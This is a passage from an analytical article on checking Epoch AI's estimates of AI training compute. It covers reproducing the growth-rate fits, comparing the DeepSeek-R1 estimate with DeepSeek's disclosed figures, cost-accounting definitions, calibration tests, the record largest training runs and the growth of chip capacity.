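An outsider can usually reproduce a published growth rate approximately, but an exact match requires the original data. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, gives most of the necessary details and links to the code. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time, and the slope gives the yearly growth factor. It calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which meant refitting the line to 1,000 random samples drawn from the set of models.

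The analysis used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 and found that compute grew 4.1× per year. A rerun should start by applying the same filters and counting the models. If the current file has more than 333, the rerun tests whether the result holds with newer data rather than reproducing the original calculation.

Some choices make much more difference than others:

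- Epoch AI defined frontier models as the top 10 by compute at release and found growth of 5.3× per year. With its earlier definition, based on how far a model was above the average for its period, the same data would have given 3.7×.
- Using any number from the top 5 to the top 20 instead gave results between 5.15× and 5.44×.
- Growth at the frontier after about 2018 was 4.2× per year without two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3× with them.

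If someone gets 3.3× instead of 4.2×, their only mistake may be including two models that Epoch AI left out. Random sampling can also cause very small differences. Two tables in the analysis give 5.26× and 5.27× for what appears to be the same fit to the top 10 models.

The code can also settle ambiguities in the text. The main text gives 3.1× to 7.3× as a 90% interval for leading language models since mid-2020, but the summary table gives the same range as an 80% interval. Running the code should show which is right.

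People outside Epoch AI can analyse its data, as Lohn did in a 2023 study that Epoch AI cites. The study used a different definition of frontier models and found that growth slowed after about 2017. Epoch AI then found a similar slowdown with its own definition. This agreement is stronger evidence of a slowdown than a rerun of Epoch AI's code would be, though errors in the data could affect both analyses.

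Epoch AI also publishes a table of the models used for its estimate of 4.4× growth per year since 2010, with their compute figures and release dates. Saving that table with the result is simpler than reconstructing the selection of models from the full file later.

DataHub's chart of notable models labels growth after 2010 as about 3.8× per year, but its line rises only 2.5× per year, from 10¹⁷ FLOP at the start of 2010 to 1.52 × 10²² FLOP at the start of 2023. The line's endpoints are typed by hand into the chart's settings, so it would stay in the same place even if someone updated the data.

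### Rerunning published code

Most figures in the model database come from individual calculations in the notes, so there is no single program to rerun. But Epoch AI keeps its estimation models for Nvidia, Google and AMD chips as notebooks, which combine code with explanations, in a public repository called ai-chip-counts. The notebooks also produce intermediate results for the companies' financial quarters, which are converted to calendar quarters in the public table.

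An outsider should be able to reproduce these estimates closely by running the version of the code from the date of the estimate rather than the current version, which may use newer assumptions. Random sampling may still cause slight differences unless the code fixes the random seed, so it is better to compare medians and intervals than to expect every digit to match.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the code is correct. Before January 2026, anyone who ran the Nvidia notebook would have reproduced its pricing bug along with the rest of the estimate. To find the bug, they would have had to compare the prices in the code with the ones Epoch AI meant to use.

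Epoch AI publishes every intermediate quantity behind each model in its estimates of chip use by AI developers. Users can then follow the calculation step by step without running code and see which assumption has the largest effect.

### Verifying unpublished inputs

None of these methods can verify an input that a company has kept private, such as the number of chip-hours xAI used for Grok 4. Trying other values shows how much the estimate depends on that input, but finding the true value requires new evidence, such as a disclosure from the developer or a source that doesn't rely on the same leak.

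## Comparing estimates with figures developers later disclosed

Developers rarely publish figures that Epoch AI has already estimated, but when they do, outsiders can measure the estimate's error. The best documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI's estimate of its cost was 3.4 times too high, and its estimate of the operations in the main training stage may have been about 100 times too high.

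### How to score an estimate

1. Find the estimate as it stood before the disclosure, with its label or interval. If only a later copy exists, older articles that quote the figure can confirm it.
2. Check that both figures count the same thing: the same model, the same training stages and the same unit, with the base model either in both or in neither.
3. Divide the estimate by the disclosed figure.
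4. See whether the disclosed figure lies inside the interval published with the estimate.

The error in orders of magnitude is:

error = log₁₀(estimate ÷ disclosed figure)

A positive error means the estimate was too high. An estimate of twice the true value has an error of 0.30, and one of half the true value has an error of −0.30. The disclosed figure lies inside the estimate's interval if the error is between −0.48 and 0.48 for a Confident rating, −1 and 1 for Likely, or about −1.5 and 1.5 for Speculative.

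To combine records with different labels, each error can be divided by the standard deviation for its label, which is 0.290, 0.608 or 0.912 under the lognormal assumption used earlier. If the labels are accurate, the root mean square of the scaled errors should be close to 1.

Sometimes a developer discloses only an upper limit. This can show that an estimate was too high, but never that it was too low.

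### Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had built the model from its earlier DeepSeek-V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. In a post from early 2025, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil estimated the compute for the stage that produced R1-Zero, an intermediate model:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

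The post gives 6.1 × 10²³, probably because of rounding. It uses 8 operations per parameter instead of the usual 6 because DeepSeek-V3's design makes generating text take more compute.

Erdil took the number of steps and the average answer length from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so he used values from an earlier DeepSeek project. He called this the biggest source of uncertainty and said DeepSeek might have used 512 questions per step, which would halve his estimate.

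Erdil then assumed the same utilization as in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, about 23 percent. At that rate, the stage would take roughly 490,000 chip-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 per hour. R1 also went through a second round of reinforcement learning, which might have doubled the cost. He still kept $1 million as his estimate for everything between V3 and R1, because he thought it was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

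### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published the cost in September 2025 with a peer-reviewed version of its paper in Nature. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes this as the company's first estimate of R1's training costs. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data.

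| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure | Estimate ÷ disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.77 |
| Total answers, R1-Zero | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |
| Chip-hours, R1-Zero | about 490,000 | 101,000 | 4.8 |
| Tokens of fine-tuning data | 6.4 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.5 |
| Cost from V3 to R1 | about $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 |

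The chip-hours in the estimate column, and the total answers and tokens in both columns, follow from the published inputs.

The cost comparison is fair because both figures use a price of $2 per chip-hour and exclude the base model, staff and experiments. The estimate was off by a factor of 3.4, or 0.53 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's post gave no confidence label or interval, so the estimate can't be formally scored, but the disclosed cost would fall just outside a Confident interval and well inside a Likely one.

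### Why the FLOP error is larger than the cost error

DeepSeek did not disclose a FLOP figure for R1-Zero, but the compute can be recalculated from the numbers it did disclose. Combining 5.3 million answers with Epoch AI's other assumptions gives about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the R1-Zero stage. Epoch AI's original estimate was about 97 times higher, an error of 2.0 orders of magnitude, which exceeds the margin for even a Speculative label.

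The average answer may have been longer than 4,000 tokens, because DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run. An average of 10,000 tokens would raise the count to about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, but the estimate would still be 39 times as large.

The cost error was much smaller because a second mistake offset most of the first. At the 8-bit peak speed Epoch AI assumed, 512 chips could do about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 198 hours. A count of 6.3 × 10²¹ therefore implies a utilization of about 1.2 percent, about 20 times lower than Epoch AI had assumed. Erdil had considered low utilization but thought even 5 percent was unrealistic.

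The post's estimate of the training time was also close, despite assuming the wrong number of chips. Erdil expected the run to take 7 to 8 days on 2,048 chips, and it took just over 8 days on 512.

If the chips ran at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, the usual hardware formula converts R1-Zero's disclosed chip-hours to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 23 times the count based on answers. The answer-based count is more credible because it doesn't depend on utilization, which is especially hard to guess for reinforcement learning.

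The estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia's reasoning model, has the same problem. Nvidia disclosed that the model's reinforcement learning stage took 140,000 H100-hours, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* converted this to roughly 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30 percent utilization. If Nvidia's utilization was as low as DeepSeek's seems to have been, that figure is more than ten times too high.

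### The base model

In the database, R1's training compute should include its base model, V3. Counting operations for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the original reinforcement learning estimate raises the total to 3.9 × 10²⁴, while adding the new count leaves it at 3.3 × 10²⁴. The original estimate for that stage was off by about 100 times, but the error changes the total by only 18 percent, so a Confident label on the total could still be justified.

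Including the base model can also make a cost comparison misleading. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the base model's cost at about $6 million, on top of the $294,000. Epoch AI's $1 million estimate was 3.4 times the $294,000, but it would look six times too low if compared with the combined cost.

### Whether Epoch AI corrected its figure

Epoch AI does not seem to have corrected its articles. A November 2025 copy of the original post, made two months after the disclosure, has no correction note. A copy of its article on scaling, also from after the disclosure, still gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 percent of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* still gave the $1 million figure in June 2026.

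One of the scaling article's arguments uses the old figure. The article cites R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra as its two examples of models with more than 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training, and concludes from them that OpenAI's reasoning models were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs. The new count puts R1 well below 10²³ FLOP, and the figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra depends on the assumed utilization. With a lower starting point, reasoning training could also have grown for longer before reaching the scale of the largest runs.

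It is unclear whether Epoch AI changed R1's record in the database, since its changelog doesn't cover individual models. Comparing copies of the database from before and after 17 September 2025 could show a change in the "Post-training compute (FLOP)" column, which DataHub's field list includes along with a notes column for it. The total in the main compute column might barely have changed.

### Remarks about cost and scale

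Developers sometimes give only a rough idea of a model's cost. Epoch AI based its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on Anthropic's description of the cost as "a few tens of millions of dollars". At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the range implies a cost of roughly $15 million to $140 million. This is wider than Anthropic's phrase suggests, which leaves room for error in the price and utilization.

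Epoch AI used the remark to make the estimate, so testing the estimate would require separate evidence, such as a FLOP figure from Anthropic. If Anthropic disclosed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the point estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ would be off by 0.23 orders of magnitude, and the disclosed figure would be inside the range.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a slightly better check, because Epoch AI inferred its estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores. At the same price and utilization, that much compute would cost about $50 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The estimate is consistent with his description, which would also fit any figure from perhaps $20 million to $90 million.

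A developer can also partly disclose a model's compute by comparing it with another model's. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. With Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, this gives 8.4 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because Inflection had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2. If both the 40 percent and the 1.0 × 10²⁵ are right, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 percent more than Epoch AI's figure. But Inflection didn't train GPT-4 and may have relied on an outside estimate.

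Anthropic made a broader statement in December 2026. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company wrote that its leading models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers only "most of the Claude models we released this year", so the largest ones may have used more.

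This limit can't be matched to a particular record without knowing which models it covers. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 exceeds the limit, but Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025. It would be somewhat surprising if Opus 4 had used more compute than most of the following year's models, so the statement is weak evidence that Epoch AI's figure is too high.

### Research spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic

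Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their finances, sometimes including their compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used disclosures from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
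| Disclosed R&D compute spending | $141 million | $216 million |
| Estimated share for final training runs | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final training runs | about $32 million | about $27 million |

Only the spending totals come from developers' disclosures. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs, mostly by converting FLOP figures from Epoch AI's database into dollars. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, since companies pay for training before they release a model.

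The disclosed totals set only a loose upper limit on the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's disclosed spending is 4.4 times the estimate for its final runs, and Z.ai's is 8 times. Z.ai's limit is also uncertain because its figure covers fees to outside compute providers but not hardware it owns.

The ceiling does little to constrain an individual record. For example, Denain and Wu estimate that the video model Hailuo 02 cost $5 million to $51 million to train, and that whole range fits within MiniMax's total. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs drops from 22.6 to 12.2 percent.

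The conversion to dollars also depends heavily on utilization. The article's main text gives a range of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, as mentioned earlier, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The count for R1-Zero suggests the lower range is at least possible.

Denain and Wu hoped for more data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic went public. Anthropic's filing followed in October 2026, and Forlini (2026) reported on the company's plans in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. These plans are little evidence of how existing models were trained. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the price and utilization used above, that would buy about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 70 times the limit Anthropic gave for most of its 2026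 models.

Company filings are more useful for testing estimates of a company's total capacity. If a filing gave a developer's capacity, readers could compare it directly with Epoch AI's interval for that developer, much as they could compare Amazon's Trainium2 disclosure with Epoch AI's chip count.

### Differences in what counts

Two accurate figures for the same model can differ widely if they cover different work. In Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, the authors propose rules for laws that apply above a compute or cost threshold. Their rules differ from Epoch AI's in several ways:

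| Activity | Epoch AI's training compute | Casper and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and discarded versions | Excluded | Included |
| Training a teacher model that produces data for the final model | Not part of the definition | Included |
| Another developer's freely available base model | Included | Excluded |
| The developer's own recently released base model | Included | Regulators may require it |
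| Work done only to reduce risks to society | No exemption | May be excluded |

The difference can be large for a model like Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia built on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Training the Llama model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI would include that compute in Llama-Nemotron Ultra's total. Under the proposal, Nvidia could leave it out because Meta had released the model freely, and count only the compute Nvidia itself used. The reinforcement learning stage took only about 10²³ FLOP, even by Epoch AI's estimate.

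Casper and colleagues criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending a narrower count. Its guidelines leave out recomputation (repeating calculations during training instead of storing their results) and discarded branches of development. A developer that follows these guidelines may report fewer operations than its chips performed. An estimate that counts only the necessary operations would match that figure better than one that counts every operation.

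Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example of misleadingly narrow accounting. DeepSeek reported a cost of less than $6 million, but it had improved the model with data from an R1 model and left out the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues concluded that the true cost was "much greater". DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000 for R1, which weakens this part of their argument because adding it would raise the total by only about 5 percent.

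That doesn't settle the full cost of developing V3. DeepSeek released V3 before R1, so the teacher was presumably an earlier version of R1, whose cost may have been different. The company also gave no cost for its trial runs with a smaller model on A100 chips, so the effect of including all experiments is still unknown.

### How many cases a test would need

In none of these cases did the developer later publish a FLOP figure for a model whose total training compute Epoch AI had already estimated. No one seems to have published a test of whether nine in ten true values fall within the intervals for Epoch AI's confidence labels.

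The closest thing to a systematic comparison is Epoch AI's check of its benchmark method, described earlier. In five of the seven published comparisons, the estimate was within a factor of three of the true value, and all seven were within a factor of ten. This suggests that estimates from benchmark scores should usually be labeled Likely rather than Confident. But the check covered only one method and a few models, and it didn't test the labels that staff assign to records.

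A proper test would need at least 20 independent cases for each label. If the intervals are accurate, the chance of five or more of 20 disclosed figures falling outside them is only 4%, so five or more misses would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. If the intervals contained only 70% of true values, this test would detect the problem about three times in four.

Detecting a smaller calibration error takes more data. If the 90% intervals actually contained 80% of true values, a test would need around 70 cases, with 12 misses as the cutoff, to have about the same chance of detecting the error. Showing that the intervals are too wide would take 29 cases without a miss, because a shorter run could easily happen with accurate 90% intervals.

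Using the size of each error, as in the standardized score above, gets more information from the same number of cases. But several models from one developer aren't fully independent cases if Epoch AI made the same assumption about all of them.

Comparing an estimate with a disclosed figure also requires knowing which interval the estimate reports. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave a low estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP and a high estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the range should contain the true value eight times in ten, not nine.

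Epoch AI could create more test cases without waiting for new disclosures. Someone who hasn't seen a developer's reported figure could estimate it from the other public information and assign a confidence label. This would test the estimating process, though only for models from developers that publish their compute.

### Which developers disclose

Even 20 cases per label could give a misleading result, because the developers that disclose the most are not typical. Companies that release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and Meta, often publish the parameter count, the amount of data or the chip time, which makes their models' compute easier to estimate.

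Estimates for closed laboratories' models are harder to check. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes 19 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the 19 is labeled "High-precision", and they include all ten of the models labeled "Speculative". The division between open and closed isn't exact, since xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 are labeled High-precision based on public statements. Still, accurate estimates for open models would be weak evidence that the figures for GPT-4.5 or Claude Opus 4 are accurate.

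Developers may also be more willing to publish a figure when it makes them look good. A low training cost suggests efficiency, and Casper and colleagues warn that companies can lower the apparent cost by counting narrowly. If low figures are more likely to become public, outside estimates will look too high on average. The R1 and Trainium2 estimates were both too high, but two cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

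### Calls for developers to publish compute

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* summarizes an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, that urged researchers to report their compute consistently. Epoch AI argued that this would help separate the effects of scale from those of better algorithms, help forecast new capabilities and give regulators concrete information. It also provided a calculator to make reporting easier.

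More recently, Ritchie (2026) asked company leaders to publish the training compute of each of their models. The request appears in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a summary of an Our World in Data article from 7 December 2026. Ritchie quotes promises of openness from Amodei and from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and argues that the companies already know their models' training compute and could release the figures right away.

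Disclosed figures for older models would be especially useful for checking Epoch AI's work, because its estimates for them are already public. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed the compute for all 19 of their models in the mid-2025 list, only 11 could be scored with the formula above. Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure for the other eight, so readers could only check whether those models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

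## How far the headline numbers have moved

Epoch AI's best-known headline number is the yearly growth rate of training compute. Since 2022, the main published rates have mostly been between 4× and 5× a year, and most of the differences come from measuring different models over different periods. These differences still matter in projections because they compound every year.

### Growth rates since 2022

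Sevilla and colleagues found in February 2022 that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Doubling every six months equals growth of 4× a year, and doubling every 5.2 months equals 5× a year.

The May 2024 rows below come from Epoch AI's update of that paper, and the update recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. The 2025 row comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The November 2026 rate is from the Epoch AI dashboard, and its interval is from a September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's main findings.

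| Published | Period | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 2010 to early 2022 | 98 milestone models | 4.4× | 3.8× to 5.3× (95%) |
| February 2022 | Late 2015 to early 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2.3× | 1.6× to 3.0× (95%) |
| May 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 notable models | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| May 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | Top 10 at release | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
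| May 2024 | 2018 to May 2024 | Top 10 at release, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| May 2024 | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | Top 10 language models | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| 2025 | Since 2020 | 42 language models, top 5 at release | 4.8× | Not given |
| November 2026 | Since 2020 | Top 5 language models | 5× | 4× to 6× |
| December 2026 copy | 2010 to September 2025 | 428 notable models | 4.7× | 4.3× to 5.2× |

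Growth rates for similar sets of models have changed little. For notable models since 2010, the rate was 4.4× in 2022, 4.1× in 2024 and 4.7× in the latest results. For the largest language models since 2020, it was 5.0×, then 4.8×, then 5×. The apparent rise from "4-5x" in 2024 to 5× in 2026 comes mostly from a change in which models the headline figure covers.

Epoch AI uses other growth rates elsewhere on its site. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training runs using a trend of 4.6× a year. In an analysis of what drives the growth, Epoch AI found a rate of 4.17× a year for top-10 models since 2018.

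### New models, other periods and other definitions

Between the 2022 paper and the 2024 update, the number of compute estimates in the main fit rose from 98 to 333, and the period they cover grew by more than two years. The estimated growth rate fell only slightly, from 4.4× to 4.1×, and each rate lies inside the other's interval.

The choice of period can matter more. When Epoch AI used only models released before June 2020, it estimated that training compute grew 3.2× per year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models, compared with 4.1× and 5.3× for the period up to May 2024.

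The choice of models matters at least as much. In the same update, notable language models since June 2017 had a rate of 9.5×, because they started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020. OpenAI's main GPT models alone gave 10.9×, but that estimate used only five models, and its interval ran from 4.0× to 62.6×.

Changing a definition can move a number without any new data. On its main database page, Epoch AI defines a "frontier" model as one of the top 10 by compute at release, but its field guide uses the top 5. The narrower cutoff removes many models from the count, leaving 138, but hardly affects the growth rate. Switching from the older definition had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 3.7× to 5.3× on the same data.

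### A modeling choice in the China analysis

Different ways of fitting the line can give different results, even with the same records, period and definition. Epoch AI compared language models from China with those from elsewhere, using a copy of its database from 7 January 2025. It found growth of 4.8× a year since 2018 for the 60 models from outside China.

The program could fit either one straight line or two lines with a break between them, and each line had to cover at least 10 models. With that minimum, it selected a single line. When Epoch AI lowered the minimum to 5 models, the program selected a break in late 2019, with growth of 4.4× a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls the minimum "somewhat arbitrary".

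Other reasonable choices also gave lower rates. Choosing the fit solely by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity, gave 4.3× a year. Using only the largest model at each point gave 4.2× since late 2021. Over five years, the difference between 4.8× and 4.4× compounds to a factor of about 1.5.

The choice of fit also affected the comparison with China. Epoch AI's preferred fit had Chinese models growing at 2.9× a year, which put them about two years behind. The fit with the best score gave 3.5× and reduced the gap to about a year and a half.

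Epoch AI added rough compute estimates for 11 important models that had been missing them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that this did not noticeably change the main results.

### A large change to AlphaGo Zero's record

The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, is the clearest sign of a changed record that could affect a trend. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero would have used about 2 × 10²³. The December 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 320 times less.

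Epoch AI gives no reason for the change. In its May 2024 update, it still treated AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master as outliers that distorted the frontier trend, so the change probably came later. It also noted that most of the two models' compute went into simulating games to generate training data. If Epoch AI has stopped counting those simulations, the change is a new definition rather than a correction.

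The new figure undermines Lyzhov's earlier conclusion that growth had stalled, which was based on the largest run of 2020 being only slightly larger than the largest of 2017. In the current table, GPT-3 used about 47 times as much compute as the largest run up to the end of 2017, Google's translation system GNMT (6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP).

The change should also settle the earlier question of whether to include the two AlphaGo systems in the frontier trend. At their new values, they rank only fifth and tenth among the models in the table up to their release, so including them should now make little difference. The trend for all 428 notable models would barely change, because both systems are near the middle of the period.

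### How one wrong figure affects a fitted rate

An example shows why a record's position and the number of models matter. Suppose models' release dates are spread evenly over six years and compute grows by exactly 5× a year. Epoch AI then raises the newest model's compute estimate tenfold.

The fit is a straight line through the base-10 logarithm of compute, y, plotted against the release date in years, x. Least squares chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

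slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average release date. The calculation has four steps:

1. A tenfold increase adds 1 to the newest model's y. The newest model is three years after the average date, so the top of the fraction rises by 3.
2. For n evenly spaced models over six years, the bottom of the fraction is 3n(n + 1) ÷ (n − 1). This is 306 for 100 models and 36.7 for 10 models.
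3. The slope therefore rises by 3 ÷ 306 = 0.0098 with 100 models, and by 3 ÷ 36.7 = 0.0818 with 10.
4. Growth of 5× is a slope of log₁₀ 5, or 0.699. The new rates are 10^0.7088 = 5.11× and 10^0.7808 = 6.04×.

The same calculation works for the largest errors the confidence labels allow. The middle column is for 42 models, the number used to estimate the 2025 rate for language models.

| Newest figure raised by a factor of | 100 models | 42 models | 10 models |
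|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (limit for Confident) | 5.05× | 5.13× | 5.47× |
| 10 (limit for Likely) | 5.11× | 5.27× | 6.04× |
| 30 (roughly the limit for Speculative) | 5.17× | 5.40× | 6.60× |

An error in the oldest figure has the same effect in the opposite direction, while an error in the exact middle moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In real data, unlike in the example, a correction can also push a model into or out of the top 5.

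### Errors shared by all recent models

A shared error has a larger effect because all the affected points pull the line in the same direction. Suppose Epoch AI assumed too high a utilization for every model in the last two of the six years, so their compute estimates are twice the true values. If the recorded growth is 5× a year, the true growth is about 4.3×. This twofold error shifts the slope almost seven times as much as a tenfold error in the newest of 100 models.

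More data doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 models instead of 100, a third would still be from the last two years, and the slope would shift by about the same amount. But if the figures for all six years were double their true values, the slope would not change.

Such an error is plausible, because newer models use more reinforcement learning, where utilization is low and hard to estimate. The published intervals would not reveal it, because bootstrapping picks different samples of models but leaves their recorded figures unchanged. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each figure by a random factor between one half and two, but they did this separately for each model, so the errors tended to cancel out. Epoch AI says on its page about growth since 2010 that it assumes its estimates are unbiased.

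### The largest known training run

The figure for the largest known training run is Epoch AI's estimate for a single model, Grok 4. If that estimate is twice the true value, correcting it would halve the headline number, unless another model then became the largest. Epoch AI warns that the Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements from xAI that are "often vague".

These are the successive record holders since GPT-3, according to the December 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table of notable models:

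| Released | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2× |
| September 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.4× |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3× |
| June 2022 | Minerva | Google | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1× |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8× |
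| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0× |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.3× |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0× |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4× |

Some of these steps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, so the order of models with similar estimates is unreliable. Minerva and GPT-4 Turbo in particular may not have set records.

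The list can also change years later. In May 2024 Epoch AI described Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from October 2021, as record-breaking. The current table lists it at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the figure for FLAN 137B, a model from a month earlier. Epoch AI may have added or raised FLAN's figure since then, or may have excluded FLAN from the earlier comparison because FLAN is a fine-tuned model.

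Estimates for more recent models have also changed. This table lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over three times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. It lists Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI has also given 4.6 × 10²⁶. Neither change affects which model holds the record today, but the lower figure for Grok 3 widens Grok 4's lead over it from 9 to 43 percent.

A growth rate calculated from record holders alone also depends heavily on individual estimates. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew by 4.2× a year. If Grok 4 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3 would keep the record. If it used 3 × 10²⁷, as one literal reading of Musk's remarks implies, the rate would be 6.0× a year. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate the results.

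### Whether a 2026 model has overtaken Grok 4

Epoch AI does not appear to have named a 2026 model with a larger known training run than Grok 4, which it still listed as the largest in September 2026, 14 months after the model's release. GPT-3 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra also held the record for about 14 months. The November dashboard no longer gives a figure for the largest run, and the latest model in the December table is from September 2025, so neither shows whether a newer model has surpassed Grok 4.

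At 5× a year, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend or developers have not published enough for Epoch AI to estimate them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the first explanation for an earlier period, describing a pause in scaling up pretraining as developers turned to reasoning and spent a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP also fits this explanation, though its other models may have used more.

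The 5× headline may not yet reflect any such slowdown. According to the November dashboard, compute for the top 5 language models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Growing at 5× a year from January 2020, compute would reach that factor in September 2025, after 5.7 years, and about 60,000 by November 2026. The 10,000 figure is rounded, but it suggests that the trend covers few or no models from 2026.

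### Why chip capacity has two doubling times

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI chips that look like an original and a revision. One is for "total available computing capacity", which has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The other, dated 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, is for new capacity, which grows 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months.

New capacity is the computing power of the chips sold in a quarter. Total capacity is everything installed so far. The two can grow at different rates, especially after a surge in sales. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly 6× in 2023 and about 2.5× a year since 2024. A simplified example starts with one unit of capacity in 2022:

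| Year | New capacity | Growth | Total capacity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |

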